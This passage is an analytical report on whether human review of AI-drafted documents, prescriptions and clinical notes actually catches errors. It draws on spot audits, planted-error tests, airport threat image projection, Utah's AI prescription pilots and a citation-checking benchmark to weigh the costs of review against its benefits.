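Evidence from ordinary wards is less favourable. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2024 study of 37,968 high-risk doses in a children's intensive care unit. Doses with an independent double check had no fewer medication incidents than doses with a single check, and the double check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a single check. But some of the double checks may not have been independent in practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that studies often count a documented second check without establishing whether it was independent.

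Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, much as William Cranford did not check citations his supervisors had added. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems got nurses to do the checks more often, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent, and nurses can complete a check without doing it well. Zhao and colleagues recommend that policies define what makes a check independent and require double checks only where the risk is high. A law firm could apply this by double-checking every quotation and the few cases its argument depends on, and leaving routine citations to one person.

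### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Surgical checklists resemble verification logs more closely, because staff confirm each item and record that they did so. A 2009 study of a World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist and publish their compliance rates.

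David Urbach and colleagues studied surgical checklists at 101 Ontario hospitals in a 2014 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared more than 100,000 operations from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number afterwards. The hospitals reported very high compliance. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

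The surgeon Lucian Leape replied in the same journal that the checklist had probably failed because staff had not really used it. He argued that ticking the boxes is easy, but getting a surgical team to stop and talk takes training and time, and three months was too short. Ontario's death rate was also less than half the starting rate in the 2009 study, which left less room for improvement, and the Ontario result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

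Leape's explanation is plausible but convenient, because a defender can blame any disappointing result on poor use. It would be more persuasive if the hospitals had not relied on their own reports to measure use. Either way, the Ontario results are a reason not to judge a verification log by how many staff complete it.

### Making the second check independent

The closest experimental evidence on AI comes from a study of decisions rather than drafts, which didn't use a language model. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting a simulated AI's advice about food, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that lets staff choose their own review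 software may end up with a less effective kind.

For AI drafts, the first reviewer could pass on the list of claims but withhold the passages and outcomes. The second reviewer would fill in those columns from the sources, and the two would then compare logs. This takes longer than handing over a finished log, but a finished log would prime the second reviewer just as the first nurse's answer primes the second nurse.

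Independent logs also let an organisation estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a month's drafts, the second finds 10, and 6 errors appear in both logs. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. If so, the drafts contained about 20 errors. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

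The estimate will usually be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. It is useless if the second reviewer has seen the first one's log, because the overlap then mostly reflects copying.

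## Can spot audits, planted errors and automatic checks show whether review is real?

Spot audits and planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes, although a small organisation will get only a rough answer. In a spot audit, someone re-checks a random sample of approved work, which shows how many bad drafts get through. A planted error is one the organisation deliberately puts into the review queue to see whether reviewers find it. Automatic checks can catch some errors that a careless reviewer misses, but they don't measure review.

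### Re-checking a random sample

Suppose a share f of approved drafts would fail a re-check. One randomly chosen draft passes with probability 1 − f, so n drafts all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Drafts re-checked | Chance of a failure if 1% are bad | If 5% are bad | If 20% are bad | What the true rate could still be if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
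| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |

The last column gives the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For samples of 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of drafts gives nearly the same rate.

A small sample is often enough to expose serious problems. CNET eventually corrected 41 of its 77 AI-drafted stories. An editor who re-checked five of the 77 at random would have had a 98% chance of picking at least one that needed correcting.

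These figures assume that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who finds 70% of errors and sees no failures in 100 drafts can rule out only failure rates above about 4%. The auditor therefore has to open the sources, and should not be the person who approved the draft.

Random selection matters because reviewers don't treat all drafts alike. An auditor who looked only at the green-marked applications in the ICO's recruitment case study would have found careful review and missed the red ones that the manager rejected after a glance. Letting reviewers choose which drafts to submit is worse, and they shouldn't know which drafts will be audited before they approve them.

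Auditors who check drafts that seem doubtful will probably find more errors, but they can't use those drafts to estimate the overall failure rate. It's better to draw a random sample first and count any suspicious extras separately.

### What a small team can learn

A law firm that files ten briefs a month and re-checks two of them will re-check 24 a year. If all 24 pass, the true failure rate could still be about 12%. If one fails, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. The firm can still learn from that failure by asking the reviewer what happened.

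At 24 re-checks a year, the firm can't learn whether a change has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, it would need about 435 re-checks before the change and 435 after, and each set would take about 18 years.

A small team will learn more by looking for skipped checks than for errors that got through, because skipped checks are usually much more common. In the earlier example, reviewers skip 40% of drafts, but only 2.9% of released drafts contain a serious error. An auditor who re-checks five drafts has a 14% chance of finding at least one serious error. If the auditor can tell which drafts nobody checked, the chance of finding at least one skipped check is 92%.

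This works only if reviewers leave some evidence, such as a verification log or a database's search history. Even then, a search history shows that someone opened a case but not that they read it.

### Planting errors

A spot audit of approved drafts doesn't show how many errors reviewers caught, because those errors have already been removed. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers find, which would make "meaningful oversight" measurable. No organisation appears to have published results from doing this with AI drafts in daily work. The nearest evidence comes from simulations such as Joshua Biro's, in which doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies.

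Planted errors need to resemble the ones that AI tools make. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a 2026 test of citation-checking software, describes a method that would also work for testing people. The researchers altered some of the citations in real appellate briefs from before ChatGPT. To make a false quotation, they replaced a word or two with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". To make a mismatched citation, they gave one real case the name of another and repeated the change throughout the brief, so that nobody could spot it as an inconsistency.

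An employer should plant a mix of errors similar to what its spot audits find. If it plants only invented cases, a reviewer who confirms that each case exists without reading any will get a perfect score.

The worst outcome would be releasing a planted error, since a law firm, for example, would then have deliberately put a false citation before a court. The safest method is probably to give the reviewer an altered copy and keep the original for release. Software can reveal the planted error as soon as the reviewer decides, transfer any other edits to the original, and block release until a second person confirms that the planted text is gone. Hospitals could use old cases instead of live messages, because even a short delay might harm a patient.

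If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 90 planted errors. If the organisation plants one error in every 50 drafts, it will need 4,500 drafts. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error.

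The result can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Harlan Mills proposed this idea for software bugs in the early 1970s. Suppose the same reviewers find 30 real errors. If real and planted errors are equally hard to find, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so the drafts contained about 50 and about 20 remain. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number remaining could be from about 8 to 47.

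### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with this method, which they call threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software shows that it was fictitious. It also alerts screeners when they miss one. The item is never in the bag, so a miss does no harm.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use the results to judge individual screeners. They recommended combining data over time to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of images that represent the threats screeners need to find. They also warned that some images are much harder than others because of the item's angle or the clutter in the bag.

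Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used four months of such data in a 2016 study of how working conditions affect screeners. Screeners found fewer of the false threats during longer shifts with many bags, and the decline began within the first ten minutes of busy shifts. Records of only whether a screener had looked at each bag would not have revealed this.

Stored images don't test everything. News reports in 2015 revealed that undercover inspectors had got mock weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, including body searches, so they don't give a detection rate for X-ray screeners. But they suggest an organisation should let outsiders design some of its tests.

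Image screening is an imperfect comparison for reviewing drafts, because a screener can see the threat in the image, while a false quotation may look the same as a real one. Planted errors in drafts therefore mainly test whether reviewers open the sources. They are better for checking whether review is real than for measuring how alert the reviewer is.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI tool read résumés less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If planted errors have a similar effect, they would improve review as well as measure it. But the measured detection rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

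### Objections to planted errors

Reviewers may resent planted errors if they feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Employers should be able to reduce this resentment by telling reviewers that planted errors exist, but not when to expect them, and by using the results to improve the process instead of ranking people. The results rarely justify a ranking, since two reviewers who find 12 and 15 errors out of 20 could easily be equally good.

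Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, much as some people learned to remove ICML's hidden marks. For example, the benchmark's invented cases have citations to series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. An experienced Californian lawyer might notice this without looking anything up. An employer can reduce this problem by using each planted error only once and copying new ones from recent real mistakes.

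Planted errors add work. If each one takes 15 minutes to find, explain and remove, 90 of them take about 22 hours, plus the time to create them. They might also distract reviewers from real errors. Radiologists who find one abnormality are more likely to miss a second, an effect known as "satisfaction of search". The employer could guard against this by revealing the planted error and then having the reviewer finish checking the draft.

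### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation might move from reviewing everything to reviewing a sample. Nolla Health has permission to let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and will run until 5 October 2027. Although the pilot involves prescriptions, a company could phase out full review of routine letters in the same way.

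ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review, based on Nolla's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a human.

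Accounts of the sampling differ. ABC News reports a 10% sample each month in the final stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly reviews of a sample. Moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there is still none by the 500th patient, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. The two stages would almost certainly expose an error that affects one patient in 50, but would have only a 39% chance of exposing one that affects one in 1,000.

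A group of 100 patients is also too small to test the 95% agreement target precisely. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Assuming one decision per patient, a system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would have about a 20% chance of missing the target, and one with a true rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of meeting it.

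A bigger concern is that measured agreement could rise in the second stage, when one physician reviews a prescription the AI has already chosen, simply because fewer people are looking. Suppose the AI is wrong in 8% of cases and a physician notices 60% of the mistakes. One physician would disagree in only 4.8% of cases, and the system would pass. With two truly independent physicians, as in the first stage, at least one would object in 6.7% of cases, and the system would fail.

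Nolla could test for this by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. It could also plant some faulty prescriptions during the first stage, when nothing reaches a patient without approval. Neither news report mentions planted errors.

Reviewers' independence also matters. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides for state-vetted outside auditors, who can receive anonymised data on individual patients. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

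The final stage is more likely to detect serious mistakes when more people use the app. If the app has 1,000 patients a month and makes a serious mistake with 0.5% of them, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of that month's five mistakes. With 200 patients a month, the chance falls to about 10%. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, but only with mistakes that patients notice.

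Utah has set higher thresholds elsewhere. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes a pilot in which the company Legion's AI handles prescription renewals. A physician must review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement with the AI must exceed 98% in the first group and 99% in the second. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes another renewal pilot, in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible because an AI may handle one kind of drug well and another badly.

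The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The complaint is fair, because reviewing a sample protects only the patients in it, and everyone else depends on the AI being right. But continuous review protects patients only if the physicians catch mistakes, and a sign-off on every case doesn't show that they do.

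### Compulsory links and attached cases

Some proposals for courts would catch false citations without relying on a lawyer's diligence. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that lawyers link every citation to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case should find nothing to link to. Since 2020, New York's Commercial Division has required links to other documents in the same case, and its judges may require links to legal authorities too.

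The rule would probably catch many fabrications, but unless the judge orders otherwise, its model text exempts people without lawyers, who were responsible for about 60% of the incidents in the April 2026 tracker. A working link may also lead to the wrong case if the AI has attached an invented case name to a real citation number, so a person or software has to compare the name in the brief with the name on the linked page.

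The June 2026 National Law Review article that called disclosure rules ineffective would go further by requiring lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would reject any brief with a citation that had no matching copy. The article responds to the objection that this creates extra work by saying that lawyers already have to check their citations and can download each case as they read it.

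A chatbot can write the text of a hallucinated case, so the article is also wrong to argue that such a case could never pass because it has no text. When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce the decisions they had cited, they filed purported copies that ChatGPT had written. The filing system would need to get each case from a trusted database itself, or compare the lawyer's copy with the database's version.

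Attached cases would be more useful if software also searched them for every quotation in the brief. This search should have caught the seven false quotations in *Kapahi*, where all the cited cases were real.

### What citation-checking software finds

*Who Checks the Citations?* tested software that does more of this work. Its full set of 1,300 excerpts contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have an error. Most excerpts come from the altered appellate briefs. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided that language models wrote for an earlier study.

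The researchers tested five models as agents that could search the web and the free legal database CourtListener, and read court opinions. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8. GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without searching. Claude Code found 62.8%.

| Error | What a checker needs | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
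| Case that doesn't exist | A database | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation number from different cases | A database | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | The opinion, with official page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | An understanding of the opinion | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Finding more errors also meant raising more false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. The share of false alarms would be higher in real briefs, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations were bad, a larger share than in real briefs. If errors were ten times rarer and the software flagged good citations at the same rate, roughly one in 20 of GPT-5's flags would be right, and one in five of Claude Code's.

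A false alarm has some use if it makes someone open a case they would otherwise have skipped. But after 19 false alarms, a lawyer may not check the twentieth flag carefully.

Many false alarms happen because the software can't find a real case. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. In the test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. If a court automatically rejected any brief with a missing citation, and each citation had a 10% chance of being missing, a flawless brief with 20 citations would have an 88% chance of rejection. A court that relies on free databases should therefore ask filers about missing cases instead of rejecting their briefs.

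The results may understate what software can do, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025. It also hit its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test excerpts, so a higher limit would probably help. But full briefs are much harder than short excerpts, and the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The software also found over ten slips by human lawyers in the original briefs, such as quoting "jurisdiction over all" where the source had "jurisdiction of all". Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents at or before filing, which would give people without lawyers a chance to correct mistakes.

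The most serious gap is in catching real cases cited for claims they don't support. GPT-5 missed about one in six of these errors and Claude Code missed a third. They could miss more in real briefs, because most of the benchmark's examples misstate a case's main ruling, while a lawyer's brief may rely on a side remark or stretch a ruling slightly too far. Even experts can disagree about such cases. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the benchmark's labels for this type of error, the two experts agreed on 95%, and the rest were borderline.

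As fabrications become less common, real sources that don't support the claim will probably make up more of the errors reviewers need to find. *Udo v. Garland*, the real case that Mike Singh Sethi wanted to substitute for an invented one, would pass a link check and an attached-copy check. A keyword search would even find its passage about reports on conditions in a country, though that passage doesn't support his argument. If software puts the same green tick beside a case that exists and a case that supports the claim, lawyers may stop reading the opinions. The software should label *Udo* "case found, support not checked" until someone has read it.

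## When is compulsory human review worth its cost?

Compulsory review is worthwhile when errors are common or very harmful and reviewers catch a good share of them. The case for reviewing every draft weakens as AI tools improve, because each check takes about as long as before but fewer drafts contain an error. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts.

### The cost of finding one error

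Suppose a check takes t minutes, a share p of drafts is faulty, and reviewers find a share d of the faults. The average time spent for each error found is

t ÷ (p × d)

If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each draft and catches 60% of the faulty ones, finding one faulty draft takes about 2.8 hours when 10% of drafts are faulty and about 28 hours when 1% are.

Whether 28 hours is too much depends on how much harm the error would do to everyone it affects, not just the reviewer. A misspelled name in an internal memo isn't worth 28 hours of anyone's time, but an invented case in a court filing might be, since it can get a lawyer suspended and damage the client's case.

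### Does checking take as long as writing?

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. The physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content, but reported no significant time saving over writing the reports themselves, which typically took at least 15 minutes. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox" because physicians are liable for the whole report and so have to check all of it, however accurate the AI is. The finding about time rests on the physicians' own ratings of how much they saved.

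*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) similarly argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script can take more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning first.

Most long documents probably can't be checked quickly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, contains tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts needed over an hour, on average, to judge which finished version of a task was better. A full check would probably take longer, because verifying every figure in a report is harder than ranking two reports.

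The largest study of editing work comes from Dartmouth. News reports such as Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describe it as an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues trained models on about 144,000 of those conversations and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

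Software compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and counted the additions and deletions needed to turn the draft into that reply. The best result, on 100 partly synthetic messages, implied 26% less editing than writing from scratch. On 300 real messages, small models that the researchers had trained for the task averaged a reduction of about 14%.

These figures may understate how useful the drafts are. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24%. Clinicians evidently word their replies very differently, and few would rewrite three-quarters of a colleague's good answer. The study didn't measure editing time, so it can't show whether the drafts save time.

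### Reviewers can make good drafts worse

In a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted notes with possible diagnoses. Experienced primary care physicians then edited the notes, and other physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

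The editing physicians thought 40% of the notes' sections needed changes likely to matter clinically. But their edits improved the diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When they edited notes written by less experienced doctors, the diagnoses improved in 20% of scenarios, so the reviewers could help when the draft left more room for improvement.

Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less time than a full consultation had taken in an earlier study. The researchers warn that text consultations with actors differ from normal practice and probably understate what clinicians can do.

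Harmful edits can quickly cancel out the benefit of review. Let h be the chance that a reviewer introduces an error into a sound draft. Each review then removes, on average,

p × d − (1 − p) × h

errors. Suppose h is 0.5% and the new errors are as serious as the old ones. When 10% of drafts are faulty, the cost of removing one error rises only from 2.8 hours to 3.0. When 1% are faulty, it rises from 28 hours to about 159. If h is above roughly 0.6%, review adds more errors than it removes.

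*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in older research, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, and worsened results when the AI alone outperformed people.

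Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI advice. On bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of these experiments involved choosing between fixed options, and they predate today's models. Newer tests give mixed results:

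| Test | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | Not compared here | 90% | 76% |
| Mixed questions, with software choosing whose answer to use | 50% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Quiz questions, with people choosing among AI answers | Just over a third | About 75% for the best AI on the team | 81.7% |

The deception result comes from *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), in which people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI prediction. The mixed questions come from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of those questions, and the software couldn't identify which ones. The participants came from an online panel, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Experts might correct more errors, but current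 models would also make fewer of them.

The quiz result from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is more encouraging, but people were mostly picking the better of two AI answers instead of supplying their own. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most relevant positive result for document review. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each legal requirement for one was met, and people with AI help generally did better than either people or the AI alone. They followed some wrong recommendations, but gained more from the right ones.

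A model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) may help explain these differences. In it, a person's contribution depends partly on how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. If that is right, a reviewer who opens the court opinion or remembers the consultation can improve a very accurate draft, while one who only rereads the draft has little to add. Telling people whether they were right may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' studies and found tentative evidence of better results where participants got this feedback.

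Margondai and colleagues conclude that organisations shouldn't add people to AI workflows as a "compliance gesture". They favour using people where people add something, such as handling exceptions, and openly automating the rest. This seems the strongest position against universal review, because it holds even if AI makes mistakes, as long as the AI does better without a reviewer than with one.

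### Checking only the doubtful parts

An organisation could save time by checking only the output most likely to be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much people would still have to review. The study covered six kinds of financial document work, including extracting terms from fund documents, reconciling balances and summarising filings. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored outputs.

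Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the tool's lowest-confidence outputs and stop once no more than 1% of all outputs were still wrong. He chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share a person must check | Cases where errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Answer with sources and a confidence score | 49% | 17 of 20 |
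| The same, plus the AI checking its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

A "case" here is one combination of model and task. The paper presents self-checking as the only set-up that fails to stay within the error limit, but the difference between 17 and 16 is a single case and could easily be due to chance.

The 100% figure comes more from the method than from the data. If a tool gives no confidence score, this reviewer can't choose which answers to check and has to check them all. But a manager could choose by task, since every model extracted fund terms perfectly in every set-up, while about 20% of the reconciliation answers were wrong.

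The confidence scores were also fairly weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. They averaged about 0.63 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below Ahuja's standard of 0.70. For summaries of real filings they scored 0.52, so checking the least confident statements first would have been little better than checking statements at random.

This is a first estimate by one independent researcher, who also set the standards. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error in the outputs they check. If they caught only 60% of errors, far more would remain.

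Cho and Sun's *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows how much evidence it can take to skip human review safely. One model answered questions about financial reports, and a stronger model scored the answers and sent weak ones back for revision. The researchers wanted to release answers without human review only if they could be 90% confident that at most 5% of the released answers were wrong.

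They also tried six rules that released an answer after the checking model had given several high scores in a row. Four of the six exceeded the 5% limit, with error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%. The other two released at most 1.3% of answers.

Cho and Sun's method uses expert judgements of a sample of answers to set the rule for releasing answers without review. With 1,000 judgements, an average of 2.5% of questions skipped review. With 5,000, 24% skipped review, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. If judging an answer takes as long as reviewing one, the method with 5,000 judgements starts to save time after about 20,700 questions.

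An organisation that already reviews everything could use its past reviews as the sample and save most of that cost. But this works only if the reviewers were accurate, because any errors they missed would make the AI look better than it is. Cho and Sun's test avoided this problem by using corrected benchmark answers in place of expert reviews. Their guarantee also holds only while the AI models stay the same, so an organisation would have to test again after an upgrade.

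### Reasons to keep a person

Rare but severe errors are the best reason to review everything, particularly when nobody can undo the harm, as when a patient acts on the wrong dose. Suppose one letter in 5,000 contains a mistake that would do as much harm as losing 10,000 hours of work. If reviewers catch 60% of these mistakes, reviewing a letter prevents an average of 1.2 hours of harm, about seven times the 10 minutes a check takes. But an organisation that re-checked 300 letters to see whether it could stop reviewing them would have a 94% chance of finding no such mistake.

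Human reviewers can catch errors that automatic checks miss. A second AI system may cost less than a human reviewer, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two leading models and 0.41 for people and a model. People were right on 12.7% of the items when one of the models was wrong.

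Checking the facts in a draft can also miss omissions. In an example from Patient Care Online's report, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

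In another example, from Ahuja's own study, one of the answer keys was wrong, so models lost marks for correct answers. Every automatic check passed, and the mistake was discovered only because a result looked implausible.

Courts, patients and clients want a person to be responsible for a document. That is a good reason to name someone, but it doesn't by itself require that person to check every draft. Florida's rule, for instance, makes the signer responsible for the citations without prescribing a check. In medicine, there is little evidence on whether holding people responsible improves the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

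One reason to require human review is that people may want someone to consider their case even if software would be more accurate. Many authors at ICML, for example, insisted on reviewers who were banned from using AI. Someone facing the loss of a job or a benefit has an even stronger claim to human consideration. Cost per error is the wrong measure here because people are owed this consideration whether or not it changes the result. This reason applies to letters that decide something about a person, but hardly to product descriptions or routine code changes. A nominal review doesn't satisfy it, because nobody has considered the case.

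### Scaling review to risk

A rule that scales review to risk requires more checking where errors are more likely or more harmful. Suppose a law firm produces 100 court filings and 900 routine letters a month. Errors affect 10% of the filings and take 200 hours each to fix. They affect 1% of the letters and take 10 hours each to fix. Checking a document takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of errors.

Reviewing the filings takes about 17 hours and saves 1,200 hours. Reviewing the letters takes 150 hours and saves 54. The firm should therefore review every filing and stop reviewing every letter. It could spend some of the 150 hours checking the filings more thoroughly.

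Whether to review the letters depends on an error rate the firm may not know. If 3% of the letters are faulty instead of 1%, reviewing them saves 162 hours and is barely worthwhile. A firm that re-checked 100 letters and found no errors still couldn't rule out a rate of 3%.

| Rule | What the organisation needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | The detection rate, and the overall error rate to judge whether the cost is justified | Reviewers skim, and the few dangerous drafts get no more attention than the rest |
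| Scale by type of document | The error rate and likely harm for each type | A dangerous draft falls into a low-risk type |
| Scale by the tool's confidence | How often the tool is wrong when it is confident | The tool is confidently wrong, or an upgrade changes its behaviour |

The one real advantage of universal review is that nobody has to predict which drafts are dangerous, so it is a sensible way to start with a new tool, as in Utah's prescription pilots. But an organisation that keeps it without measuring the detection rate doesn't know whether the review is worth its cost. Margondai and colleagues suggest that regulators should set measurable standards, such as a minimum detection rate, instead of just requiring a person to be present.

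A rule that requires review only for riskier drafts also needs ongoing random checks of the drafts that skip review, because otherwise nobody will notice if their error rate rises. Since a writer in a hurry has an obvious reason to call a filing "routine", the rule should base the level of risk on the document's possible consequences, not on how polished the draft looks or how confident its author is.

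Organisations can set different levels of review for different parts of a document. Software can look up every citation in every draft at little cost, while a person checks the quotations against their sources and reads the cases the argument depends on. In a patient letter, a clinician could check every dose and diagnosis but skip the directions to the clinic. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar approach in which physicians approve a report section by section, but they haven't tested whether it saves time. They also argue that the law and insurance would have to change, because a physician who remains liable for every sentence has good reason to keep checking them all.
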